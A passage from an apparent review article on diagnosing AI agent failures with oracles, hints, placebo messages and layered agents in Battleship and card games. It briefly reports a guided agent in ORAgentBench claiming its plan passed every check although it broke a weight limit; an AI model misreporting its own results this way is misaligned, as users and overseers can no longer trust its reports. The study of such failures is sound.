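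Levelling the baselines means that the same improvement produces about the same gain for each model, at least when the compounding formula is roughly right. Under that formula, halving the errors per step would raise any model that starts at 30% success to about 55%, whether its task has 20 steps or 60. On a fixed task of 50 steps, the same improvement would add 7 points for a model with 90% accuracy per step, 20 points at 95% and 17 points at 99%.

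The drawback is that models of different sizes then face different tasks. For example, larger models tended to gain more from the state oracle, but this may be because they used the information better or because they needed it more, since their tasks were longer and gave them more to track. Testing a small and a large model at both task lengths would help separate these explanations. The study also reports averages over all task lengths, which compare all model sizes on the same tasks, but the baselines are then unequal again.

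The different starting points also make it hard to compare GridWorld with the other two worlds. By the compounding formula, halving the errors would add about 25 points in ListWorld and 12 in GridWorld. Harmful effects, however, can lower the score further in GridWorld.

### What the oracles added

Most experiments used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). After levelling, planning helped models of every size by a similar amount. Pruning the history helped the 4B and 8B models but hurt the 14B and 32B ones.

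The most useful oracle also differed between worlds. In ListWorld it was pruning, which suggests that old moves and reasoning distract an agent from the current list. In TreeWorld it was state tracking, probably because the agent often has to return to branches it passed earlier. In GridWorld, planning helped, pruning lowered the success rate, and state tracking made little difference.

GridWorld already reports the agent's position after every move, so the state oracle mostly repeats what the agent has just read. The small gain from the oracle therefore doesn't show that these models are good at keeping track of where they are, since they barely need to in GridWorld.

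The averages by model size also hide a difference between worlds. Pruning hurt the 14B and 32B models on average over the three worlds, but Rakhsha and colleagues report that it helped Qwen3 models of every size in ListWorld. The two findings use different selections of task lengths, which may account for part of the conflict. Otherwise pruning must have hurt the larger models in the other worlds, most likely in GridWorld. Someone using the 32B model for a task like ListWorld would wrongly decide against pruning if they relied on the average.

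The study's abstract says that planning consistently improves performance across settings, but Google's Gemma 3 models got only "minimal benefits" from it in ListWorld. This makes sense if the models could already tell which element to remove and struggled mainly to work out its position.

Some smaller problems affect all these comparisons. The prompts included worked examples, and Rakhsha and colleagues rewrote them for each configuration because models did worse when the examples looked different from the real episode. This was sensible, but configurations therefore differ in their examples as well as their oracles. An oracle also helps only if the model follows it, so a gain may be small because the model ignored good advice. Finally, according to the study's *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), only some of the plots have error bars, so small differences between oracles are hard to judge.

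The models are small or old. The Qwen3 models ran without their long-reasoning mode, though they did write some reasoning before each move, and the largest model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. The results therefore don't show that current agents need planning help more than state-tracking help. The more durable finding is about the method. Even with exact oracles, the same assistance can help one model and hurt another, and changing the task's rules can change which capacity seems to be missing.

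### Supplying everything except execution

Sinha and colleagues start by supplying everything a task needs except the ability to carry it out, rather than adding help to a bare agent, and then measure the errors that remain.

The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge and the sequence of words supplies the plan, so the model only has to execute the plan.

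The failure rate in this experiment is a residual, like the application gap in the Minecraft study, but it has fewer possible causes. The plan and the knowledge are complete and correct, so a bad plan or a missing fact can't cause a wrong total.

Execution was hard even on its own. Without its long-reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first word right, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

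Even this residual doesn't correspond to one simple skill. Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately and found the models nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers. The models did somewhat worse at keeping a running total of numbers they received directly, and worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. Testing only lookup and addition would have missed these weaknesses.

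Another experiment by Sinha and colleagues helps explain what pruning does. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, small models still became less accurate by turn 100, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed close to perfect. Models of every size made more errors as the number of errors in the history increased.

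A long history therefore seems to hurt a model through both its length and the mistakes in it. Pruning removes both problems. The harm from length shrinks as models grow, which fits the finding in *LUMINA* that pruning helped only the smaller models on average. The harm from past mistakes doesn't shrink, so it can't explain that pattern. Neither effect explains why pruning made the larger models worse. Pruning may have removed useful notes from their earlier reasoning, but neither study tested this.

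Sinha and colleagues also tried showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and its performance improved significantly. This simple form of pruning suits the task unusually well, because the only past information the task requires is the latest total.

Earlier mistakes no longer affected the Qwen3 models when their long-reasoning mode was on, but asking Gemma 3 to think step by step didn't have this effect. Long reasoning also greatly increased the number of words that models could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 processed 2,176 words and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet processed 432. These 2025 figures show how much an execution gap can depend on how a model is run.

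The experiment can show that execution fails even with a perfect plan, but because it isolates execution so cleanly, it can't show what share of an ordinary agent's failures comes from execution. Sinha and colleagues note that many real tasks allow several correct plans and let the agent undo its mistakes. They consider doing well at the dictionary task necessary for reliable long work, but not sufficient.

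### Whether help narrows the gap between versions of a task

Help can also raise success on every kind of task without fixing the weakness a researcher cares about. *TARSphere* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a simulated robot that fetches objects and delivers them to people. Each basic task has harder versions. In one, something blocks the way or a person or tool is temporarily unavailable. In another, the instructions change partway through. In a third, the robot needs information or work from someone else.

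Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash controlled the robot with and without four kinds of help with execution: moving, holding objects, locating objects and mapping the surroundings. Xu and colleagues then asked whether the help narrowed the gap between the basic task and each harder version. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Version | No help | All four kinds of help | Gap to basic task without help | Gap with help |
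|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic task | 60.0 | 66.7 | | |
| Disruption | 50.0 | 60.0 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Changed instructions | 46.7 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Coordination with people | 43.3 | 50.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |

The change in each gap is an interaction between the help and the version of the task. This has an advantage over measuring only the gain in success rate, because help that made the agent more careful in general, and so raised its success rate equally on the basic and harder tasks, would leave the gap unchanged. The gap narrows only if the help raises the success rate more on the harder version.

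Xu and colleagues conclude that better execution doesn't necessarily make it easier to handle changed instructions or work with people. That is plausible, since a better grip does little to help a robot notice that an order has changed. The robot's basic skills also had little room for improvement. In separate tests without the extra help, it grasped objects successfully in 229 of 240 trials.

However, the numbers are too small to settle the matter. Each version had 30 tasks, so one task accounts for 3.3 percentage points. The help added three successes in the version with disruptions and two in each of the others, including the basic version. The only gap that narrowed was the one between the basic version and the version with disruptions, and it narrowed by one task.

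If all the runs were independent, the change in a gap would have a standard error of about 18 points. Even if the help had closed the 16.7-point gap for coordination with people, the change would have been within the range of chance. A task-by-task comparison should be more precise, but it requires the individual results. Xu and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive. An unchanged gap in this table is weak evidence that the help had no effect.

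## Whether a hint supplies missing knowledge or only changes what the agent tries

Rakhsha and colleagues could give their agents exact help because a program could supply the right move at every step. For most work, someone has to write the help by hand, and a written hint usually does several things at once. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) tested agents on managing two simulated workers in Cairo, who had two afternoons to buy parts and assemble as many USB desk lamps as possible. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivered an average of 1.0 lamp per trial, and 9.2 when given a one-page note from a fictional previous manager.

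The note contains facts, such as where to buy parts and which electrician can wire them. It also gives advice by listing what went wrong for earlier managers. Without the note, the agent bought too few lamp stands and gave up looking for more, but it could have avoided both mistakes without learning anything new about Cairo. Ahmed and Khalil think much of the difficulty came from not knowing where to buy parts and how to organise the work. But every hinted trial included the whole note, so we can't tell how many of the extra 8.2 lamps came from the facts.

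The same note raised Claude Opus 5.5 only from 2.2 lamps to 4.6. The smaller gain doesn't show that Sol lacked more knowledge than Opus, because Ahmed and Khalil revised the note twice while testing it on Sol, and some of its advice addresses Sol's own mistakes.

A hint can also help for reasons mostly unrelated to the facts in it. Like the Minecraft hints, it may signal that something is worth investigating. Any added message also lengthens the prompt and interrupts the agent, which may then work harder or spend its effort differently. The success rate alone can't show which of these happened.

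### A control message with no useful content

Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients may improve simply because they received a pill, so researchers give some of them a placebo. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of control with agents that work on security exercises in a simulated computer network.

The main task is meant to test whether the agent can remember information. The agent has to find a randomly generated value, complete a series of other steps and then use the value again. A program records checkpoints along the way, including whether the agent ever saw the value. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished only 5 of its first 15 attempts. It saw the value in 6 attempts and finished 5 of those, so poor memory doesn't explain 9 of its 10 failures.

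From the records of failed runs, Shao and colleagues suspected that the agent was confusing two types of service on the network. To test this, they ran each generated network three times:

- *Baseline*: the agent received no extra message.
- *Rescue*: the agent received a message explaining which services were of which type. The message didn't reveal where the value was or how to complete any later step.
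- *Placebo*: the agent received a message with the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information.

Both messages arrived just after the agent's second completed command, however the run was going, so neither could go mainly to runs already in trouble.

An earlier version of the experiment shows why the timing of the help matters. Shao and colleagues first helped at the later stage by reminding the agent of the value it had seen. Both runs got that far in only two of five pairs, and all four of those runs succeeded, so the researchers learned almost nothing from the test. They then moved the help earlier and tried it on five networks. The agent saw the value in five rescue runs, four placebo runs and two baseline runs, which may mean that almost any message would help.

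The main study used 92 new networks, with the messages and the analysis fixed in advance. Five placebo runs crashed for technical reasons, which left 87 pairs. The agent saw the value in 83 of the rescue runs (95.4%) and 57 of the placebo runs (65.5%). It finished the task in 94.3% of rescue runs and 64.4% of placebo runs.

Shao and colleagues compared the pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two runs had different outcomes. Only the rescue run reached the value in 29 pairs, and only the placebo run did in 3. If the information made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

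So the gain depended on what the message said, not just on receiving one. But the placebo doesn't show whether the message helped by supplying a fact or by directing the agent's attention. The rescue message told the agent which services were which, but it also drew attention to a type of service the agent had been neglecting. A fourth message that mentioned those services without explaining them would help distinguish the two effects.

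### The same message and a newer model

Shao and colleagues then repeated the study with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same networks and messages, and the result reversed. The newer model reached the value in 90 of 91 placebo runs (98.9%) but only 72 of 91 rescue runs (79.1%). In 19 pairs only the placebo run reached the value, and in one pair only the rescue run did.

Gemini 3.7 Flash almost always found the value without the information, so the rescue message could add almost nothing to what the model knew. The message must have done harm by changing what the agent did, but Shao and colleagues don't establish how.

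The newer model also failed at a different stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 97.6% of the runs in which it saw the value, while Gemini 3.7 Flash finished 36.1% of such runs.

The baseline runs provide information that the comparison of rescue and placebo leaves out. The table covers all valid runs, so its percentages can differ slightly from those for the matched pairs. The baseline figures for Gemini 3.7 Flash follow from the published totals if no run can finish without seeing the value.

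| Model and outcome | Baseline | Placebo | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash saw the value | 72% | 66% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash finished | 70% | 64% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the value | 96% | 99% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash finished | 24% | 44% | 31% |

The hint in Gemini 3.7 Flash's rescue runs raised its finishing rate by about 7 points over baseline, but the placebo raised it by about 20. Compared with the placebo, the information lowered the rate by 13 points. A team without a placebo would have seen only the 7-point gain and might have concluded that the model lacked a little knowledge about the network.

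The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on these differences. The 20-point effect has a standard error of about 7 points if the runs are independent, and nobody predicted it. The 13-point drop in the finishing rate could be due to chance (p = 0.08), although the drop in seeing the value almost certainly isn't. Still, the results illustrate how a hint could produce a gain while its information did harm.

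For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the placebo runs did slightly worse than the baseline runs, though this too could be chance. The value of the information is therefore 30 points compared with the placebo and 23 points compared with no message. The first figure estimates the effect of the content, given that the agent receives a message. The second is the gain from adding the hint to a real agent. Reporting all three arms lets readers use whichever comparison they need.

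A placebo comparison can also show that the assistance had little effect to explain. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), language models judged cases with 47.9% accuracy when given a real explanation, 45.8% when given a placebo explanation and 45.0% when given none. These differences are well within the range of chance.

### Looking for the change in behaviour

*ORAgentBench* (2026) compared what agents did with and without written expert guidance on 107 operations research problems, such as packing goods or planning routes. With guidance, agents ran an average of 3.37 more commands per task and worked 0.90 minutes longer. The guidance helped when it led agents to diagnose more problems and search more widely, but hurt when it changed how they framed a problem without leading to enough correction.

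Guidance helped on one task and hurt on another. In a packing problem, the unguided agent left no solution, while the guided one placed all 38 items and checked the result. In a problem about collecting medical waste, the unguided agent got a perfect score. The guided agent reported that its plan had passed every check, but the plan broke a weight limit in two midday time windows. If guidance makes an agent work longer, just telling the agent to keep going may produce some of the same gain. A control message with only that instruction would test this.

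An agent's response to false information shows more clearly that it is following the content of its notes. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on software services with incomplete documentation. The agents succeeded in 63% of tasks without notes from earlier work and 100% with valid notes. When a change to the service had made the notes out of date, success fell to 23%, because every agent began by using the old meaning from the notes. If the notes had helped only by encouraging care or effort, outdated notes should have helped too.

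The same experiment shows that an agent may follow a note even when it has better information. With complete documentation, agents succeeded in 88–100% of tasks without notes, but in only 26–49% with outdated notes. Some copied an old field name from their notes even though the tool definition gave the current one. The notes changed which knowledge these agents used, although they lacked none in the usual sense.

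Reading the agent's reasoning may not settle the matter, because a transcript that never mentions a hint is weak evidence that the hint had no effect. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), correct hints roughly doubled Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on one set of abstract reasoning problems, from about 41% to 82%. But when correct hints appeared without any framing, models often acknowledged them less than 10% of the time.

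### Agents that can organise their notes but don't

An agent may also have the knowledge it needs and fail to apply it. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, StructMemEval, to distinguish agents that can't organise information from agents that don't try.

The agent reads a long series of messages and stores what it needs in an external memory. Shutova and colleagues cleared the conversation after each message in the mem-agent system, which stores notes as text files, so the agent had to answer later questions from its notes. The tasks involve family trees or company hierarchies, changes of state such as moving to another city, shared expenses, and a user's tastes in films and books. These tasks are easy with well-organised notes and nearly impossible without them.

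Some agents received a hint about how a person would organise the notes. Shutova and colleagues reason that if an agent fails alone but succeeds with the hint, it was able to do the task but didn't recognise what the task required. If it still fails with the hint, they take it to have trouble carrying out the method.

The table gives some of the results in per cent. Mem0 is another memory system.

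| Task and model | Memory system | Without hint | With hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking, GPT-4o mini | mem-agent | 57 | 74 |
| State tracking, GPT-4o mini | Mem0 | 29 | 60 |
| State tracking, Gemini 2.5 Pro | mem-agent | 64 | 79 |
| State tracking, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mem0 | 62 | 81 |
| Shared expenses, Gemini 2.5 Pro | mem-agent | 0 | 10 |
| Shared expenses, Gemini 3 Pro | mem-agent | 53 | 60 |

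Hints helped a great deal with state tracking. GPT-4o mini with Mem0 failed all 14 scenarios that had four or five changes, but solved 8 of them with the hint. The gains for shared expenses were small. Gemini 3 Pro's gain amounts to three more correct answers out of 45 when calculated by averaging the individual results that Shutova and colleagues publish. The averages printed in the same table don't match those results and would show a loss.

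An example shows what the state-tracking hint changes. A user who lives in Bali has two neighbours there and a third in Montreal. Without the hint, the agent gives each neighbour a separate file marked "neighbour". When the user moves to Montreal, the agent updates the user's location but not the neighbours' files, and later lists all three as current neighbours. With the hint, the agent lists neighbours by city in the user's own file, so a move requires only one update.

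The better layout leaves the agent less to do, so the hint helps with execution as well as with the choice of method. The agent's failure to try that method therefore can't explain all of the gain.

The hint for family trees and hierarchies is further from a simple cue. Shutova and colleagues publish it in full, and it's several pages long. It specifies the file for each person, provides code that records a relationship in both people's files, and sets out a search procedure with worked examples. An agent that succeeds after reading this has shown that it can follow a detailed method, but not that it already knew the method and failed to think of it. Success after a one-sentence hint, such as a suggestion to treat the people as a network, would be better evidence of that.

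Shutova and colleagues also examined the errors that remain. In the expense tasks, agents skipped transactions, recorded some twice and occasionally invented them. One set of notes includes a sandwich that nobody in the conversation mentions. Agents handle most messages correctly, but a mistake becomes likely over hundreds of messages, and a single missing payment usually makes the final settlement wrong. Knowing how to lay out a ledger doesn't prevent any of these errors, and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored zero on these tasks even with the hint.

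On some tasks, agents already score too high for a hint to help much. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the hierarchies without a hint, compared with 16% on the longest expense tasks. Shutova and colleagues report that newer models follow hints better but still often fail to organise their notes unprompted.

### Hints with more and less detail

Varying the detail of a hint can show how much an agent needs to be told. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which is based on a public competition to train GPT-2, a small language model, as fast as possible. Participants cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 3 between June 2024 and May 2025. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent receives the code for one record and has to match the next.

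The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovers:

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time).

If the old record is 10 minutes and the new one is 8, an agent that reaches 9 minutes scores 50%. An agent that changes nothing scores about zero, and one that slows the program down gets a negative score.

The agents received pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-code), a description in ordinary language, a short paper about the change, or a combination of these. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the speed-up on average. The table gives the average percentage recovered with hints across the five search methods that Zhao and colleagues tested.

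| Model | Pseudocode | Description | Short paper | Pseudocode and description | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 41 | 20 | 16 | 33 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13 | 7 | 13 | 24 | 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 16 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 9 | 18 | 16 | 23 |

The best combination of search method and hints recovered 46%, using o3-mini with all three hints. On average, though, o3-mini did better with pseudocode alone than with all three hints, while DeepSeek-R1 gained most from having all three. Which hints help most depends on the model, so the hints don't form a simple scale from less help to more.

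DeepSeek-R1 also did worse with a single hint than with none. Without hints it often left the code unchanged, which doesn't lower the score. With a hint it attempted complicated changes, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these introduced bugs. The hint was correct, and the score fell because the agent tried something harder, so the lower score doesn't mean that the agent knew less or had become less able.

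Adding knowledge can also fail to raise an agent's score. One record relies on FlexAttention, a programming tool that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. Zhao and colleagues gave the agents text from a blog post about it, including examples. DeepSeek-R1's score on that record fell from 9% to 7%, and o3-mini's fell from 10% to 6%. The agents may have lacked the knowledge and been unable to use it when they got it, so the result doesn't prove that they already knew the tool.

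Pseudocode shows which change to make and also gives part of the implementation, so o3-mini's success with it doesn't show that a lack of ideas was the only problem. These were early-2025 models, and a current agent may need much less help with the programming.

Hints that supply different things can be easier to interpret, though they can still overlap. In an example from *The Agent's First Day* (2026), an agent earned 0.31 of the available credit without help, 0.62 with the correct input data, and 0.85 with only the name of the right method. The separate gains, 0.31 and 0.54, add up to more than the missing 0.69. The 0.85 score is also misleading by itself, because the agent used the right method on wrong data and reached a wrong answer.

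*Sanzaru* (2026) tested vague hints by giving teams of agents general principles for communicating about puzzles, at three levels of explicitness. No level included information about the particular puzzle, and none improved GPT-5.6-Luna's success rate.

*Puzzling-Bench* (2026) found signs that the amount of help matters, using puzzles that people had posted online with hints. Removing the hints from 40 puzzles lowered the accuracy of GPT-6.1 Sol by 10.5 points and Claude Opus 5.5 by 15.0. Nearly all the loss came from puzzles with two or more hints. The study also reran 215 puzzles that never had hints to measure chance variation. Overall accuracy changed by at most 1.4 points, but 9 to 13 puzzles flipped each way between right and wrong. At that rate, about two of the 40 hinted puzzles would flip each way by chance, so Sol's loss of about four puzzles is suggestive at best.

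### Measuring how much help an agent needs

When an agent fails every attempt, researchers can add help until it succeeds and measure how much help it needed. An agent that needs ten pieces of help this year and three next year has improved, even if it scores zero without help both times.

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this idea to evaluate dangerous capabilities. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe how it works:

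1. At each step, the model generates several possible actions.
2. A program ranks them by how probable the model considered them.
3. A human expert reads down the list and selects the first action that should make progress.
4. If the expert selects action number i, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

Choosing the first action counts as 1 bit of help, the second as 2.6 bits and the tenth as 6.8 bits. The total over all steps is the help the agent needed. The method also converts this total into an estimate of how often the agent would succeed alone, by multiplying together 1/(i(i + 1)) for every step, where i is the number of the action chosen at that step.

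The conversion is flawed because it counts 1 bit of help for a step even when the model's first choice is right, and each bit halves the estimated chance of success. An agent that faces 20 trivial steps therefore gets an estimate of about one in a million, although it might succeed every time. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on tasks where they could measure the real success rate. The estimates were consistently much too low and bore little relation to the real rates.

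The bits may still be useful for comparing two agents on the same task, since both face similar trivial steps. But they don't measure knowledge alone, because the expert can also reject a bad plan, a clumsy command or a useless detour, and these rejections all count as bits.

Phuong and colleagues also divided tasks into milestones and multiplied the chances of completing each one to estimate the success rate on the whole task. Højmark and colleagues found that this worked well if agents had to complete the milestones in the set order. When any correct final answer counted, agents found other routes to it, so the estimates were too low, and for seven of ten tasks the real success rate lay outside the method's interval. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a later Google DeepMind document (2025), still recommends measuring gradual progress where possible and names milestones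 as an example.

Researchers have since used simpler help in games. When an agent gets stuck in *EscapeBench* (2024), a set of escape-room games, the system gives it the next location and action and tells it to follow them. *FlashAdventure* (2025) takes hints from complete walkthroughs of adventure games. In one detective game, an agent without hints reached only one milestone in 1,000 turns, so researchers gave it a hint whenever it made no progress for 100 steps. Counting the hints gives such an agent a score above the floor.

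The hint count, however, depends on the designers' choices. EscapeBench puts the actions in one fixed order, even where several orders would work, and always offers the first one the agent hasn't done. An agent that has already completed later actions may therefore get help with one it would have reached by itself. The designers also choose how many steps count as being stuck, and a higher threshold leads to fewer hints.

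Measuring the least help an agent needs to succeed also assumes that it would still succeed with more. *Hint Tuning* (2026) tested this by giving models more and more of a worked line of reasoning. Between 36% and 50% of problems needed no hint. But models that succeeded with one amount of reasoning always succeeded with larger amounts in only 25–32% of problems. In the rest, adding more could make them fail again. If a model succeeds with 5 portions of the reasoning, fails with 6 and succeeds with 7, the 5 may reflect luck as much as what the model lacked.

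Counting how often an agent asks for help can overstate how much help it needs. The robot system in *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026) can consult a second model, Astra, when it runs into difficulty. It did so in 62% of episodes on a demanding set of tasks and 16% on an easier set, which is roughly what one would want. On a third set it asked in 38% of episodes, although it would have succeeded alone about 96% of the time from the points where it first asked.

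Agents can also ask too little. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removed necessary information from tasks and gave agents a way to request it. Agents succeeded in 75–89% of tasks when they had all the information from the start, but in only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. The study attributes the difference to judgement and says it "is not about capability". But noticing that information is missing is arguably a capability too. A hint hides whether the agent has it, because the hint arrives before the agent has to notice anything.

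## Adding planning and memory layers to agents that play Battleship and a card game

Knowing when to ask is also central to Collaborative Battleship, a game that Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* A captain searches for ships hidden on an 8-by-8 grid. On each turn, the captain either fires at a square or asks a partner, who can see the whole board, a yes-or-no question. The captain has 40 shots and 15 questions.

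In *How Much LLM Does a Self-Revising Agent Actually Need?*, Jeong and Son (2026) built a Battleship captain from separate layers, which they added cumulatively. In their version of the game, the ships cover 14 squares and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong.

### Four layers and a rule for comparing them

Ordinary code does nearly all the work in this agent, and a language model appears only in the last layer.

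- *Belief tracking*: the program keeps 500 possible arrangements of the ships and fires at the square most likely to contain one. It never asks a question.
- *Planning*: the program simulates the results of possible shots and questions before it chooses. It has separate allowances for broad, local and late questions.
- *Reflection*: the program predicts the outcome of each move, compares the prediction with what happens and updates a confidence score. If confidence stays low, it can change its own strategy settings with one of three ready-made revisions.
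- *Model-based revision*: a language model with 9 billion parameters can choose the revision instead.

The confidence score is 1 minus the average of two running error measures. By default, a revision is allowed only if the score has been below 0.72 for at least two turns in a row, three turns have passed since the last revision, and the change improves the agent's prospects in a simulation.

Jeong and Son decided in advance that the layer with the largest positive marginal gain in win rate would count as doing the "heavy lifting". A win means sinking every ship within 40 shots. They also report the F1 score, which here combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. Each configuration played 54 games, three on each of 18 boards:

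| Configuration | Wins | Win rate | Average F1 | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief tracking | 27 | 50.0% | 0.522 | 0.0 |
| Planning added | 40 | 74.1% | 0.539 | 11.9 |
| Reflection added but switched off | 31 | 57.4% | 0.552 | 8.0 |
| Reflection switched on | 30 | 55.6% | 0.551 | 8.0 |
| Model-based revision | 29 | 53.7% | 0.557 | 8.9 |

Planning is clearly the best layer under the rule. It added 24.1 points without calling a language model. If the games are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 6 to 42 points, so planning very probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

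The gain also includes the benefit of asking questions at all, because the agent with only belief tracking never asks any. Jeong and Son reply that the gain isn't "just asking questions", because the planning layer chooses which questions to ask and when. They may be right, but a comparison with an agent that asked 12 unplanned questions per game would have shown how much the planning contributed.

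Much of the value of asking questions probably also depends on belief tracking. Grand and colleagues found that choosing more informative questions raised the F1 scores of two weaker language models by only 0.021 to 0.026. The score of one of them, Llama-4-Scout, rose from 0.367 to 0.764 when it also had a program to work out the best shot from the answers and decide when to ask. Jeong and Son always add belief tracking first, so their design can't show this dependence.

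The later layers undid most of the improvement. With all four layers the agent won 29 games, only two more than with belief tracking alone. The successive changes were +13, −9, −1 and −1 wins. A rule based on the largest gain credits planning with 13 wins and does not count the 11 lost afterwards.

Most of that loss came from installing the reflection layer with its revisions switched off, so the revisions can't have caused it. Jeong and Son point out that the new layer also changed the agent's policy for asking questions, and the agent asked about four fewer per game. They call this a confound and don't treat the 16.7-point drop as the effect of reflection. The same step raised average F1 by 0.013, nearly as much as planning had, so planning would have come first only narrowly if the rule had used F1.

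A language model can also play this game well without these layers. In the revised version of the study, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini did so as captain and won 77.8% of its games, slightly more than the planning agent. The planning layer, which makes no model calls, achieved about the same result far more cheaply.

### Large effects that cancel

Switching on reflection changed average F1 by −0.001 and cost one win in 54 games. On individual boards, though, the changes were much larger:

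| Board | B01 | B15 | B11 | B09 | B17 | B14 | B02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in F1 | −0.148 | −0.085 | −0.079 | +0.076 | +0.092 | +0.099 | +0.140 |

An average near zero can therefore mean that a layer does nothing, or that it helps in some situations and harms in others. The difference matters when deciding whether to delete the layer. If a better trigger kept the gains on the four boards where the layer helped and left the other boards unchanged, average F1 would rise by 0.023, more than planning added.

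Jeong and Son think the agent lacks such a trigger. On the boards where reflection helped, it acted when the agent had been confused for several turns. On the boards where it hurt, it reacted to a brief dip in confidence and diverted shots from an area where the agent was already aiming well.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the board results are weak evidence for it because each compares three games with three others. In one B17 game that Jeong and Son describe in detail, the agent won with an F1 of 0.609 when reflection was on and lost with 0.333 when it was off. Averaged over three games, this difference of 0.276 accounts for the entire gain of 0.092 reported for the board, so the other two games together added nothing to the gain.

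Large changes in both directions can also arise without any change in skill. In *AlphaDefect*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to play the card game Slay the Spire 2 and compared versions saved at different points in training. Even when two versions were saved almost next to each other and played from the same random seeds, one won and the other lost in 14% of games. Early in the game, the two versions chose different moves where the options were nearly tied, and the rest of the game unfolded differently. A useless revision in Battleship could likewise change one early shot, turning some losses into wins and some wins into losses.

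Jeong and Son also present a chart in which the helped and harmed boards form two separate groups. The chart contains only 12 of the 18 boards, recovered from lists of the top five and bottom five, which tend to leave out boards in the middle. That selection may explain some of the gap between the groups.

Replaying B01 and B02 many times with new seeds would show whether reflection reliably hurts on one and helps on the other. As a control, similar to the placebo message that Shao and colleagues used, the agent could make an arbitrary change to its settings at the same moments. If that produced equally large swings in results, the content of the revisions would explain little of the effect.

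### A layer that rarely acts

The language model acted on 101 turns in the 54 games, or 4.3% of all turns. With model-based revision, the agent's average F1 was 0.005 higher than with revisions disabled, but it won two fewer games. In an earlier run of 18 games, revision had added two wins, so the study doesn't show whether it helps or hurts.

A small overall effect is hard to interpret when a layer acts so seldom. Its effect on the win rate is

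share of games in which it acts × average change in the win rate in those games.

Two layers can have the same marginal gain but need different improvements. A layer that acts in only 4 games out of 100 and turns all 4 from losses into wins adds 4 percentage points to the win rate. A layer that acts in all 100 games but turns only 4 losses into wins adds the same amount. The first layer already gives excellent advice and could help more by acting in more games, while the second could help more only if its advice were better.

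The 4.3% is a share of turns, but the formula requires a share of games. The model acted almost twice per game on average, which could mean once or twice in nearly every game or many times in a few. Its revisions also change settings that affect later turns, so its influence may extend well beyond the turns on which it acts.

Rare turns can also matter most. Chen and Xie (2026), in *Zero-Search Reinforcement Learning for Slay the Spire 2 with Failure-Driven Restarts*, found that the boss fight in the third act accounted for 7% of one agent's decisions but 59% of its losses. A layer that acted only in that fight would look almost inactive but could greatly affect the win rate.

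To measure a layer's effect in the situations where it acts, researchers can toss a coin each time the conditions for a revision are met, and either allow the revision or skip it. The two groups then start from similar positions, so any systematic difference between their results comes from the revisions. Comparing games with a revision to games without one would bias the result against the layer, because it acts when the agent is already in trouble. Researchers can report the effect alongside the number of times the conditions occurred.

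The low rate mostly reflects the conditions Jeong and Son set for using the language model. For these games they raised the confidence threshold from 0.72 to 1.0, so that almost any error counted as low confidence, but the remaining conditions still kept the model out of more than 95% of turns. They treat the low rate as evidence that the model is not the agent's "centre of gravity". However, the model could only choose a revision, and only when a program permitted it, so the games were a limited test of what it can do.

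### Skills and episodes in a card game

In Slay the Spire 2, the player fights through three acts with a deck of cards and improves the deck between fights. A full run takes hundreds of decisions. Chen and colleagues warn that a single run's outcome is weak evidence about the quality of play, because the cards and enemies vary at random.

Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, built a language-model agent for this game with a memory that they can switch on and off in parts. Many agents carry a growing transcript of everything that has happened. This one writes a fresh prompt for each decision from five layers:

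1. fixed instructions about the agent's role and the format of its answers;
2. the current situation and the legal actions;
3. the rules for the cards, enemies and items involved;
4. episodes, which are summaries of earlier runs, such as how a particular enemy attacks;
5. skills, which are strategic guides that appear when their conditions are met.

One skill is an instruction to hold back the agent's most important cards on turns 2, 5, 8 and 11, when a particular boss uses up the player's attack and skill cards. It can help only in runs that reach that boss, so the skill layer's average gain depends on how often its skills apply as well as how useful they are.

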